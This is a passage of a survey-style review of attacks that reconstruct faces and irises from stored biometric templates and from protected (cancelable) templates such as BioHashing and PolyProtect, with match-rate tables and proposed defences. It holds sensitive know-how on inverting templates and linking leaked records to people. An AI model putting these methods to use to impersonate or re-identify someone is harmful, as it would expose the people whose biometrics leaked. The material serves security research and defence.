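An operator might split each template across several servers, so that a break-in at one exposes only part of it. In *Face Reconstruction from Partially Leaked Facial Embeddings*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested how well faces can be reconstructed from partial templates. They deleted randomly chosen entries from templates and trained a decoder on the remaining ones, repeating each test with five different random choices. They assumed the attacker knows which positions leaked and has full knowledge of the recognition network.

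| Share of the ArcFace template | Numbers leaked (about) | MOBIO | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 40.0% | 51.6% | 12.3% |
| 20% | 102 | 91.8% | 87.3% | 47.8% |
| 50% | 256 | 99.9% | 96.1% | 80.9% |
| 90% | 461 | 100% | 96.6% | 84.8% |

With 20% of the template, the attacker matched 87.3% of the LFW faces. Half of the template worked nearly as well as 90% of it on all three collections. At 30%, however, the average for ArcFace on LFW fell to 84.8% with a very wide spread across the five runs, which suggests that one went badly.

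A fragment of a template is still useful because recognition networks spread the identity over all 512 numbers instead of storing the nose in one entry and the eyes in another. Any large enough selection of entries therefore works as a coarser template. If the entries were independent random numbers, the cosine similarity between two strangers' templates would average 0 and typically differ from it by about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries. That is 0.04 for the full 512 entries, 0.10 for 102 and 0.14 for 51. Two pictures of one person often score 0.6 or more, still well above 0.10. Real entries are not independent, so the true figures are larger, but the calculation shows why accuracy drops slowly at first and then quickly as entries are removed.

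These results apply to plain division, where each server holds some of the actual numbers. Secret sharing instead turns every number into shares that look random, and a single share reveals nothing about the number.

The result on AgeDB is again weaker, at 47.8% with a fifth of the template. The assumption of full knowledge also favours the attacker. Even so, the finding rules out the common reassurance that a breach was harmless because it exposed only part of each record.

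### General image networks as a control

George and colleagues found that separate software accepted 67% to 100% of the reconstructions from face recognition embeddings but few from general image embeddings, which shows that a generator's ability alone does not produce these matches. The general embeddings came from CLIP; DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels; and SSCD, which finds copies of pictures. Companies use networks like these to search image collections and detect reused photographs.

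The attacks were DiffMI; ALSUV, which searches a pretrained GAN; Vec2Face, a generator trained to produce faces from vectors; and Bob, which works from similarity scores. On the general networks, DiffMI scored at or near zero, and the other three scored 1% to 9%.

An operator cannot protect a face recognition template by removing the information that makes inversion possible, because recognition depends on the same information. A company that only wants to find duplicate pictures can instead use a network that captures little identity information.

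These figures come from small samples and a loose match threshold. George and colleagues set the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, which for ArcFace was a cosine similarity of 0.105. According to Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, ArcFace needs a threshold of 0.24 on LFW to reach an FMR of 0.1%. The looser threshold makes the 67% to 100% look better than it would at a normal setting. The 1% to 9% for the general networks may include chance matches with strangers, so a stricter test would probably lower those figures too. Each attack was tested on only 100 or 200 faces.

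Bob's low rate on CLIP may be due to a mismatched decoder. Bob used the same decoder for every network, although that decoder came from work on face recognition embeddings. GMoE-FTI's tests showed that a mismatched decoder can fail completely even on templates full of identity information. Vec2Face is better evidence, because the researchers trained a separate version for each general network and its rates were still only 3% to 5%. George and colleagues work for Persona, which sells identity verification and has an interest in general networks being safe to use, but their conclusion agrees with the simple matcher's poor results on the same embeddings.

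They also tested a defence that deletes the directions in an embedding that best separate people. It made recognition from the general embeddings harder but left the already low inversion rates about the same. They did not apply it to ArcFace, where it would have destroyed the template's function.

### What the benchmarks leave uncertain

Most of the people in these tests are public figures. The recognition networks in Idiap's experiments were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a large set of celebrity photographs, and Arc2Face was trained on 42 million pictures from the web. Some of the people in LFW and AgeDB may well appear in both training sets, and a network trained on a person's face could produce a better template or image of that person than of a private person. MOBIO reduces this concern, since its 150 participants were not chosen for being famous and the Arc2Face attack still matched every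 one of their templates. But MOBIO is a small set of cooperative volunteers, and neither it nor the celebrity sets resemble a national register or the users of an aid programme.

The shared training data also affects the tests of transfer. All six recognition networks that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues attacked were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, so Ho and colleagues' finding that misleading features carry over between networks trained on the same photographs applies here. A commercial system with private training data would provide a more independent test. The rates for ElasticFace or Swin are therefore good evidence that related software accepts the reconstructions, but weaker evidence that an unrelated system at a bank or border agency would.

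The match rates also depend on the threshold. George and colleagues write that operators aim for an FMR between one in 10,000 and one in a million, which is 10 to 1,000 times lower than the 0.1% used in most papers. A stricter threshold would reduce the match rates, though perhaps not by much when the reference is the original photograph. In Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's paper, the sample reconstructions score between 0.60 and 0.82 against the originals, far above ArcFace's threshold of 0.24 on LFW. But these are selected examples, and the same paper shows failures that score 0.10 to 0.16. Scores are lower when the reference is another photograph of the same person, so a stricter threshold would probably eliminate many more of those matches.

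Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel reviewed eleven papers on earlier attacks in 2023 and found none that had tested reconstructions in front of a camera. Two of the papers ran their images through commercial software that checks for a live person, but without photographing the images first. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel did carry out camera tests, and kept those results separate from the match rates for direct input.

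The largest open question for privacy is how far to trust the details in a reconstructed face. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel examined which parts of their reconstructed images led the recognition software to match them to the same person. The eyes mattered most, followed by areas such as the nose and lips. Hair, skin texture and overall face shape often mattered little, and they conclude that templates do not encode these features well. Using Arc2Face, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues report reconstructions that match but show the person at the wrong age. The attack also performed poorly on extreme expressions and poses, and sometimes changed the person's apparent ethnicity.

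Better generators do not solve this problem, and they may make it harder to notice. Viewers can see that a blurred face is a guess, but with a sharp one they cannot tell which features came from the template and which the generator added because they are common in its training data. An investigator or journalist who published a sharp reconstruction to identify someone might cast suspicion on the wrong person.

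Reconstruction may fail more often for older people and people with dark skin. The failures shown in both the StyleGAN3 and the 3D work are concentrated in these groups, which the researchers attribute to bias in the data used to train the recognition network, the generator and the attack itself. They give examples but no match rates by group, so the size of the difference is unknown. A thief is less likely to impersonate the people affected with a reconstruction, but a reconstruction that circulates is more likely to show a face that is not theirs.

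## Reconstructing irises from iris codes

Researchers have attacked iris templates far less often than face templates. The main experiments date from 2011 to 2022, and most target iris codes, which are binary templates computed from the iris's texture with fixed filters. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker needs, which may be the filters, a comparison score, or a large collection of irises with their templates.

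### Attacks that use the filters

In *How to Generate Spoofed Irises From an Iris Code Template*, Venugopalan and Savvides (2011) assumed that the attacker knows how the target system computes its codes. From a person's code, they calculated a texture that the system's filters would turn back into nearly the same bits, and they embedded it in a photograph of someone else's iris. The code records only the phase of each filter's response, so the second iris supplied the missing amplitudes. When software compared the result with the first person's record, the distance fell within the range of genuine matches.

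In their survey, Gomez-Barrero and Galbally give two inversion attack match rates (IAMR) for this attack at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, more than 96% in one table and 92.6% in another. The lower figure is better documented, because the survey traces it to a specific graph and table in the original paper. Both figures come from the easiest kind of test, in which the researchers made one image for each code and the software that had produced the code compared that image with the original scan. The scans came from 132 people.

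Kong, in *IrisCode Decompression Based on the Dependence between its Bit Pairs*, explains mathematically why a code gives away so much. Any unrolled iris image I can be written as

I = Σ ⟨gⱼ, I⟩ ξⱼ + remainder

Here gⱼ is one of the filters, ⟨gⱼ, I⟩ is the coefficient it produces when applied to the image, and ξⱼ is a fixed pattern for that filter. The remainder is whatever the filters do not respond to, such as overall brightness. An iris code stores the sign of each coefficient but not its size. If three filters produced 3.2, −0.7 and 1.5, the code would hold 1, 0, 1. Kong therefore describes an iris code as a heavily compressed image, in which each bit stores one coefficient very crudely.

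Kong estimated the missing sizes from photographs of other people's irises. He tested the method on 4,928 photographs from two public collections, using 2,048-bit codes like Daugman's. The codes computed from the reconstructions were identical to the originals, so a stricter threshold could not reject them.

The reconstructions also matched under recognition methods that compute templates differently. Kong programmed eight such methods and used them to compare each reconstruction with the photograph its code came from. In 14 of the 16 combinations of method and collection, close to 100% of the reconstructions were accepted at an FMR of 0.1%. Against other photographs of the same eye, the reconstructions matched about as well as a copy of the original saved as a JPEG at a quality setting of ten, which is very heavy compression. The methods were Kong's own versions of published ones, so the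 results are weaker evidence about commercial products.

Kong's attack needs the exact filter settings, but he does not consider them secret, since anyone with a running copy of the software can work them out. He recommends that operators protect iris codes as strictly as the photographs taken at enrolment.

### An attack that uses only comparison scores

Galbally and colleagues developed an attack that doesn't require knowing the filters. The attacker has a stolen code and a program that returns a score for any trial image. The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best images in a population of trial images and makes small random changes. The search started from computer-generated irises, so no real photograph contributed to the results.

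The researchers used one photograph of each of 420 eyes, from 210 people, and computed a 9,600-bit code from each photograph with open-source software. They ran the search five times per code, stopping when an image's code came within a distance of 0.3 of the original. In that software, codes from different eyes rarely came closer than 0.4. All 2,100 searches succeeded, usually within minutes. The team then gave the images to VeriEye, a commercial matcher whose workings they did not know.

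The table shows the results at an FMR of 0.1% for the survey's four scenarios, which vary the software and the reference photograph.

| Scenario | Software | Reference photograph | Five images | One image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source program used in the search | The one behind the code | 100% | Not given |
| 2 | Open-source program used in the search | Another of the same eye | 98.7% | Not given |
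| 3 | VeriEye | The one behind the code | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| 4 | VeriEye | Another of the same eye | 92.8% | 66.7% |

The 100% in the first row is partly due to the design, because each search continued until its image passed. The VeriEye results are more informative. VeriEye could not find the iris in 1.4% of the genuine photographs, so no attack could have scored above 98.6%, and 96.2% is close to that limit. The last column shows how much success depends on repeated tries. An attacker with one attempt against a different program and a different photograph would succeed two times out of three.

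A stricter threshold reduced these rates only moderately. At an FMR of one in a million, VeriEye still accepted at least one of five images for 92.8% of eyes when the reference was the original photograph, and for 82.8% when it was another photograph of the same eye. With a single image, the rates were 69.0% and 49.1%. VeriEye reports a score of zero for every non-match, so its FMR cannot be measured directly, and Galbally and colleagues set these thresholds with a formula from its documentation.

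Reconstruction quality mattered more than the threshold. When the search stopped at a distance of 0.4 instead of 0.3, VeriEye accepted fewer than 10% of the results at an FMR of 0.01%, even with five images per eye. Other software therefore rarely accepts an image that is only slightly closer to the target than a stranger's iris. The researchers also let some searches run for about 12 hours, and the best images reached a distance of about 0.1. They never reproduced a code exactly, whereas Kong, who knew the filters, did.

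The reconstructed patterns do not look like the originals, so they reveal much less to a human viewer than a reconstructed face does. Galbally and colleagues also tested whether they look like real irises. They smoothed 50 reconstructions, placed them in photographs of real eyes and mixed them with 50 real irises. Twenty-five people without expertise, who spent about six seconds on each image, were wrong 37.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Fifteen iris researchers were wrong 8.3% of the time. VeriEye accepted even reconstructions without any surrounding eye, with a black disc for the pupil and a plain white background.

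### Neural networks trained on templates and images

*Resist* (Ahmad, Geiger and Fuller, 2020) trained a neural network to turn templates directly into iris images. The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) and needs pairs of irises and templates from the target system, but no knowledge of how the system computes templates. The researchers used a University of Notre Dame collection of 64,980 images of 356 people. They trained the network on left eyes and tested it on right eyes, whose patterns are unrelated to those of the left.

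They attacked three kinds of template: an iris code from fixed Gabor filters, and embeddings from two neural networks, one given the iris unrolled into a rectangle and the other given the ring-shaped iris as it appears in the photograph. The match rates below are at an FMR of 1%, ten times that of the experiments above, so they are higher than they would be at the same setting. The last column shows how often the real iris closest to a reconstruction came from the same eye, whether or not the match passed the threshold.

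| Template | Two real photographs of one eye | Reconstruction and its original | Reconstruction and another photograph | Closest iris is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris code from Gabor filters | 88.2% | 100% | 85.2% | 97.1% |
| Embedding, unrolled iris | 95.2% | 96.7% | 62.5% | 89.3% |
| Embedding, ring-shaped iris | 98.7% | 75.9% | 43.3% | 96.3% |

The iris codes were the easiest to invert. Reconstructions from them matched another photograph of the same eye almost as often as a real photograph did, whereas reconstructions from the ring-shaped embedding matched less than half as often. Ahmad and colleagues suggest this is because the filters preserve the texture of the iris and clearly mark where eyelids and lashes interrupt it. Each pair of bits in an iris code also corresponds to one known spot on the iris, while a network can spread the information from one spot over the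 whole embedding.

Ahmad and colleagues write that more accurate templates are easier to invert. Idiap's researchers observed the same for faces, but the match rates in this table do not support it. The Gabor codes were the least accurate on real photographs and the easiest to invert, while the most accurate network was the hardest to invert. How a template represents the iris seems to matter at least as much as its accuracy.

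This means an operator who stores iris codes cannot assume that a string of bits from a 1990s method must reveal less than hundreds of real numbers from a modern network. The operator also cannot count on an attack failing outside the laboratory, as attacks on deep templates often do. When Ahmad and colleagues tried RESIST on two other iris collections, no reconstruction passed the threshold, although the recognition network still worked almost perfectly on them. But they ran this test only on templates from the ring-shaped network, so it is no evidence that iris codes from a new camera would resist the attack.

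The same limit applies to the defence the researchers propose, which was to retrain the recognition network with a penalty on large internal weights (L2 regularisation). A small penalty cut the match rate against the original photograph from 75.9% to 0%, while recognition accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. The researchers suspect that their attack had adapted too closely to its training data, so a better attack might succeed. The defence also has no equivalent for iris codes, because their filters are fixed rather than trained.

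Switching from iris codes to embeddings would therefore make reconstruction harder for now, but it would not make templates irreversible. Even with the embedding that was hardest to reverse, the reconstruction matched another photograph 43.3% of the time, and the closest real iris was the right one in 96.3% of cases. The second figure matters if someone wants to link a leaked template to a person on a known list, because they need only the best candidate, not a formal match.

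Later work from the same university reduced the number of images the attacker needs. Ahmad, Mahmood and Fuller (2022), in *Inverting Biometric Models with Fewer Samples*, used 2,000 iris images, a tenth as many as RESIST. They compensated with "structured random" training, in which the attack network trains on templates from several saved versions of the target network, one randomly chosen version at a time. The table gives results for the best variant of their method at an FMR of 1%.

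| Attack on iris embeddings | Training images | Reconstruction and its original | Closest iris is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESIST (2020) | 20,000 | 75% | 96% |
| One version of the target network (2022) | 2,000 | 59% | 35% |
| Five versions, structured random (2022) | 2,000 | 72% | 53% |

The new method nearly recovered the first rate but not the second, which suggests that it learned to reproduce a particular scan better than the identity behind it. The comparison with RESIST is loose, because the two studies attacked different recognition networks. The method also assumes that the attacker can get templates from unfinished versions of the network, which developers often save for debugging. An outside thief is unlikely to have these templates. The filters that produce iris codes aren't trained, so they have no unfinished versions.

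### A much thinner record than for faces

The researchers in the 2022 study also attacked faces and irises in the same way, which allows a rare comparison. With 1,500 face photographs, the structured random method matched the original 91% of the time and found the right person as the closest match 86% of the time. For irises, the figures were 72% and 53%. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the variety of features in a face and to the background of the photographs, since they had removed everything except the iris texture from the iris images.

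The amount of training data differs even more between irises and faces. In 2020, Ahmad and colleagues knew of no iris collection as large as the two million face images that Mai and colleagues had used for their 2018 attack. Arc2Face was later trained on a large part of WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million face photographs. Sawilska and Trokielewicz (2025) point out in *Synthetic Iris Image Databases and Identity Leakage* that European data protection law requires explicit consent and strict safeguards for collecting iris images. The large face collections came mostly from the web.

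Sawilska and Trokielewicz's review covers two decades of methods for making artificial irises. It names only two groups that made images from iris codes: Venugopalan and Savvides, and Galbally and colleagues. It describes many newer generators, including GANs and diffusion models, but these mostly produce irises that belong to no real person, for training or testing recognition software.

*Generating a Biometrically Unique and Realistic Iris Database* (2025) describes a diffusion model for generating new irises, and uses a 32,400-bit iris code to filter out those that are too similar to others. The code is used to avoid matches, whereas an inversion attack tries to produce one. Michalak (2025), in *Biometric Leakage from Generative Models and Adversarial Iris Swapping*, shows that diffusion models can memorise and reproduce irises from their training data. Michalak also tested a GAN that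 swaps one person's iris for another's in an image. The swaps fooled recognition software in every case when the images resembled the training data, and in up to 70% of cases when they did not. Both risks arise from iris images, not stored templates.

Attacks on iris codes have not improved every year as face inversion has, and nobody has measured how well current generators would work against an iris code. The small number of studies makes each result less certain, because few teams have repeated one another's tests and each used its own photographs, thresholds and software. The shortage of studies is poor evidence that iris codes are safer, since the attacks from 2011 to 2013 already reached match rates above 90% with far simpler tools than attacks on faces use today.

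### World ID's codes

None of these studies tested World ID's 12,800-bit codes, but length alone is unlikely to protect them. According to Kong, in *A Statistical Analysis of IrisCode and its Security Implications*, the studies by Venugopalan and Savvides and by Galbally and colleagues between them used codes of 9,600 to 21,600 bits. A longer code places more conditions on the image, which makes an exact copy harder to find, but it also contains more information about the iris texture.

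Two other facts suggest the published results may carry over to World's system. World's iris software is open source, so an attacker can read the filter settings the 2011 attack required and compute the scores the 2013 attack required. Kong's argument also applies to any code that keeps only the signs of filter responses, provided the filters do not duplicate one another. He advises checking that condition for each system, but none of these studies checked it for World's filters.

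These attacks would still need testing on World's iris codes, because World uses its own neural network to locate the iris and its photographs differ from those in the research collections. Such differences can defeat an attack, at least one that learned from a single set of photographs, as RESIST's failure on unfamiliar collections shows. All of these attacks also need the complete code in readable form, and World ID splits its codes among several parties to prevent anyone from having it.

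If someone did obtain a readable code, a reconstructed iris would be of little use for signing up again, because a system that scans irises only to stop people enrolling twice would recognise the pattern and refuse the application. The greater risk is that an attacker could use the reconstruction to find the same person in another iris database, such as a border agency's, even if that database uses different software. This search would not require a scanner. Kong warns of this kind of linking, and Galbally's fourth scenario is the closest published measurement of it.

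### Software matches and real scanners

Impersonating someone in person also requires getting the reconstruction past a scanner. Galbally said at the 2012 Black Hat security conference that an attacker could print the image and show it to the system, "and it will say okay" (*Black Hat presentation shows iris-scanning breach*, 2012). His team had not tested this, and their 2013 paper states that the attacker must be able to feed images directly to the matching software. It recommends encrypting templates and checking that a live eye is present.

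None of the inversion studies described here reports that a reconstructed iris passed a scanner with such liveness checks. The nearest evidence is a 2006 experiment, described by Czajka and Bowyer, in which two commercial cameras accepted printed photographs of real irises as the genuine person in 15.6% and 86.7% of attempts. Those cameras are now 20 years old, and a photograph of the real iris is a better starting point for an attack than a reconstruction. In 2018, Czajka and Bowyer still considered detecting fakes an unsolved problem.

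Software that examines only the image may be a weak safeguard against artificial irises. Sawilska and Trokielewicz report a test of two detectors on GAN-made irises of a kind new to them. The error rates were 50.64% and 57.45%, no better than chance. Newer designs are meant to avoid this dependence on known fakes. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) trains a diffusion model only on genuine irises, which it learns to restore from degraded copies. The model restores genuine irises accurately but not the traces of a fake, so the system flags poorly restored images. A scanner can also check how the eye changes over a series of pictures or reacts to a stimulus, which a single image cannot show.

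## Cancelable biometrics, which transform a template with a key

Attackers can invert face embeddings and iris codes, so an operator who has to keep templates needs to change them before storing them. Cancelable biometrics do this with a transform that depends on a key, usually a different one for each person. At enrolment, the system computes the template, transforms it with the person's key and stores only the result. At each later scan, it applies the same transform and key, then compares the two protected templates without undoing the transform. If a record leaks, the operator deletes it and issues another with a new key. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) compares this to resetting a password.

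The transform must still keep two scans of the same person close together, which is the property that makes ordinary templates invertible. Designers therefore try to discard enough information, or hide enough behind the key, that an attacker cannot recover the original from the protected template.

### BioHashing and Bloom filters

BioHashing, which dates from 2004, multiplies the template by random vectors generated from the key and keeps only the sign of each result. For example, if the template is (0.6, −0.2, 0.5) and the key gives the vectors (0.7, −0.1, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.8, −0.4), the first product is 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.74, which is positive and becomes a 1. The second is 0.18 − 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.18, which is negative and becomes a 0. A slightly different scan usually gives the same signs, while a new key gives unrelated bits. *MLP-Hash* (Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel,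 2022) replaces the vectors with a small neural network whose random weights are specific to the user, and also stores only bits.

Anyone with the key knows the vectors and can tell from each stored bit which side of a known plane the template lies on. An iris code similarly records the signs of the responses to known filters, and attackers can reconstruct irises from those signs alone. Discarding the magnitudes therefore protects a template only weakly once an attacker has the key.

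Bloom filters suit iris codes. The software cuts the code into blocks and reads each column of a block as a binary number. It then sets the bit at that position in a separate array. For example, the columns 011, 101, 011 and 000 stand for 3, 5, 3 and 0, so it sets positions 0, 3 and 5 of an eight-position array. The array does not record the order of the columns or that 011 occurred twice. Losing the order also makes small rotations of the eye matter less. The key can scramble the columns before the software reads them as numbers.

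Researchers have published inversions of both BioHashing and Bloom filters. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally list an attack on BioHashing of handwriting that succeeded less than 70% of the time in a test on only five people. They also list an attack on iris Bloom filters, tested on 224 people, but give no success rate. Both attackers knew how the system computed its templates, and both studies used the easiest test, in which the reference comes from the same scan as the leaked record. These studies are too small or too incompletely reported to show how often such attacks would work.

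### PolyProtect

Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel of Idiap introduced PolyProtect, a transform for face embeddings, in *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios* (2021). They wanted it to stay irreversible even if an attacker knows all its parameters. PolyProtect takes a short run of consecutive values from the embedding, usually five, and combines them into one number:

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

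The v values come from the embedding, and the c and e values form the key. The five coefficients c are different nonzero whole numbers between −50 and 50. The five exponents e are the numbers 1 to 5 in random order. The same key applies to every run in the embedding.

For example, take the run (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2) with coefficients (10, −20, 5, 30, −40) and exponents (2, 1, 3, 5, 4). The five terms are 0.4, 2, 0.135, 0.0003 and −0.064, which add up to about 2.47, mostly from the term with exponent 1. Embedding values are small, so high powers of them nearly vanish, which is why the designers avoided exponents above 5. They went no lower than 5 because of the Abel–Ruffini theorem, which says that no general formula solves polynomial equations of degree five or higher. But the theorem rules out only a formula, and a computer can still search for an approximate solution.

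The overlap setting determines how many values neighbouring runs share. With runs of five values, the second run starts at the sixth value if the overlap is 0, and at the second value if the overlap is 4, the maximum.

Each number in the protected template gives an attacker who knows the key one equation about the embedding. An embedding of 512 values has 512 unknowns. At zero overlap, the software needs 103 runs of five values, with three zeros filling out the last run, so the attacker has 103 equations, 409 fewer than the unknowns. At maximum overlap, a run starts at each of the first 508 values, so the attacker has 508 equations, four fewer than the unknowns.

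| Overlap | Equations | Unknowns | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 512 | 409 |
| 1 | 128 | 512 | 384 |
| 2 | 170 | 512 | 342 |
| 3 | 255 | 512 | 257 |
| 4 | 508 | 512 | 4 |

Because there are fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many embeddings could in theory have produced the same protected template. PolyProtect's designers concluded that the transform is theoretically irreversible. A larger overlap keeps more information about the embedding, which makes recognition more accurate but inversion easier. As with iris codes, an attacker needs only an embedding close enough to match, not the exact original, so the designers also tested PolyProtect with a numerical solver, a program that adjusts a guess until it nearly satisfies the equations.

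### When the key leaks with the template

How much a transform protects a stolen template depends on whether the thief also has the key. *ChaRVoC* (2026), a voice recognition scheme, shows this most simply. It turns the voice into a string of bits and combines the string with a hash of the user's key using ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ. If the voice gives 1011 and the hashed key is 0110, the system stores 1101. Without the key, 1101 could have come from any four bits, but a thief who has the key can hash it and calculate 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011. After that, only the step that turned the voice into bits protects the speaker.

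PolyProtect keys would be weak even if they did not leak. There are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 ways to choose the coefficients and 120 orders for the exponents, which gives about 1.1 trillion keys, or roughly 40 bits. Modern encryption keys usually have at least 128 bits. An attacker who could check guesses could try every PolyProtect key.

Keys and templates often sit on the same device. In *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) designed a system for aid workers' phones that must work offline. The team, from the Red Cross, Idiap and the biometrics nonprofit Simprints, assumed that a thief who takes a phone gets the templates, the software and every key. ISO/IEC 30136, the standard for testing template protection, calls this the full disclosure model. The team cites Afghanistan, where the Taliban obtained biometric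 devices left by the US Army and used them to identify people who had worked with it. The team rejected homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare templates while they stay encrypted, because it requires heavy computation and protects the data only as long as the decryption key stays secret.

A leaked key also removes the gain in accuracy that a per-person key brings. If each person has a different key, the transform pushes different people's templates further apart. Stragapede and colleagues tested this on fingerprints from Ghana, using a network that recognised them badly. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 40.2% without protection and 7.1% with PolyProtect at zero overlap, but it rose to 40.8% when an impostor used the target's stolen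 key. The improvement came entirely from the key, so accuracy figures for cancelable schemes mean little unless they include the stolen-key case.

### PolyProtect in the field

Stragapede and colleagues also tested face photographs, taken with cheap phones, of 942 people from an aid project in Ethiopia. They lengthened the runs from five values to seven, so the maximum overlap was 6. Their attacker had the keys and used a solver to look for an embedding that the original, unprotected system would accept as the same person. The table gives results at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. Without protection, the system accepted 96.0% of genuine pairs.

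| Overlap | Templates inverted | Genuine pairs accepted, keys secret | Genuine pairs accepted, keys stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 98.1% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 34.6% | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| 6 | 98.2% | 99.0% | 96.1% |

As the overlap setting increases, inversion goes from almost never working to almost always working within two steps, while accuracy improves only slightly. If this solver were the strongest attack available, an operator could protect templates with little loss of accuracy by choosing an overlap of 4 or less.

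The safe settings become less safe if an attacker collects several protected templates of one person. This can happen when a person enrols in several services, or when an operator replaces a leaked record and the attacker later obtains the replacement. Each template adds equations, but the number of unknowns stays the same. At zero overlap, one template gives 74 equations for 512 unknowns, and seven give 518. Stragapede and colleagues combined templates in this way at overlaps up to 4, and inversion succeeded more often as they added templates.

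All the templates in that test came from the same embedding. If the operator scans the person again for each new record, the embeddings differ slightly and the equations agree only approximately, which should make the attack harder. Operators who expect to reissue records should therefore take a new scan each time rather than store the embedding, which would also be a risk if it leaked.

### A better solver and better keys

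In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (May 2026), Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel found that the earlier solver had made PolyProtect look safer than it was. That solver tried to recover both the length and the direction of the embedding. Face recognition software usually compares only directions, so they tested a solver that looked only for the direction. It inverted 68.5% to 100% of the templates at an FMR of 0.1%, across overlaps of 0 to 3, two face recognition networks and three sets of photographs. These rates are upper estimates for this solver, because the researchers based its starting guesses on the same embeddings it was attacking, which a real thief would not have.

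Their fix was to choose keys more carefully. For each person, the system draws a random key, protects the template with it and runs the attack on the result. If the attack succeeds, the system discards the key and tries another. The next table shows the effect for one network, iResNet100, on Multi-PIE, a collection of studio photographs of 337 people. The last two columns give the false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of genuine pairs that the system wrongly rejects. The FNMR was 0.1% without protection.

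| Overlap | Inverted, random keys | Inverted, chosen keys | FNMR, random keys | FNMR, chosen keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 95.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

Choosing keys cut the inversion rate to between 0% and 4.4% across all the tests. The chosen keys made inversion almost equally hard at every overlap, so the researchers recommend an overlap of 3, the most accurate of those tested. At an overlap of 4, the search could not find a suitable key for some people.

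Poor photographs make the loss of accuracy worse. On pictures taken inside a car with a near-infrared camera, chosen keys at an overlap of 3 raised the FNMR from 1.1% to 5.8%. Choosing a key at this overlap also took 12 to 30 minutes per person, depending on how strict the test was, and the search rejected hundreds of keys.

The researchers measured the low inversion rates with the same solver they had used to choose the keys, restarted from different guesses. The rates are good evidence that the keys resist this solver, but weak evidence that they resist other attacks. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues acknowledge this by using "worst-case" to mean the strongest attack found so far.

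### Attackers that learn from many templates

A solver works on one template at a time and needs the formula. An attacker can instead train a neural network on many protected templates paired with the faces behind them. *Breaking Template Protection* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) used learning to reconstruct faces from protected templates. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) reports that the attack worked on BioHashing, MLP-Hash and a hybrid of cancelable biometrics and homomorphic encryption, but that the reconstructed faces were noisy and blurry. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel had helped to design MLP-Hash in 2022.

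Han and colleagues produced sharper faces with face embedding mapping, which trains a small network to convert a template into the kind of embedding that an existing face generator takes as input. They tested it on 1,000 people from a collection of celebrity photographs and made five images per template. The success rate is the share of generated faces that a separate recognition network accepted at an FMR of 1%. Each column of the table shows the results for one recognition network. The transforms include SlerpFace, which rotates an embedding towards random noise.

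| Protection | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| MLP-Hash, one key for everyone | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| PolyProtect, one key per person | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |

Photographs of strangers would pass in about 1% of cases at this FMR. The images made from PolyProtect templates passed several times more often, but still in only 7.1% of cases on ElasticFace and 5.6% on GhostFaceNet. MobileFace seems to be an unreliable test, because it also accepted 45.6% of an older attack's images of the same people, while the other three networks accepted 4.1% or less.

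PolyProtect resisted this attack fairly well, even though Han and colleagues used the maximum overlap, which its designers advise against. However, the attacking network received only the protected template, without the person's key, so the result provides little evidence about a thief who has both, the situation PolyProtect's designers had in mind. The MLP-Hash result also needs care, because Han and colleagues gave every user the same random network, while its designers intended each user to have a different one. With a single key, every template is transformed in the same way, and a network can learn that transformation from other people's faces. The ArcFace success rate with this shared key was only five points below the rate without protection.

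### Hiding the photograph without a secret key

In privacy-preserving face recognition, the user's device alters a photograph so that people can no longer see the face, then sends it to a server that can still recognise it. In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo and Du (2026) attacked three such systems, PartialFace, MinusFace and FracFace, presented at leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Because the alteration runs on the user's device, an attacker can apply it to any number of photographs and observe the results. Guo and Du trained a network to extract an ordinary face embedding from the altered image, then gave the embedding to Arc2Face, the generator used in one of the strongest attacks on unprotected templates.

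The extracted embeddings identified people almost as well as photographs did. When Guo and Du compared altered images with ordinary photographs from LFW, the network was 98.8% to 99.2% accurate at telling whether two images showed the same person, compared with 99.8% for pairs of photographs. Face++, a commercial face comparison service, accepted 90.4% to 99.3% of single regenerated faces at its strictest setting, which has an error rate of one in 100,000. Amazon's service accepted 92% to 99%.

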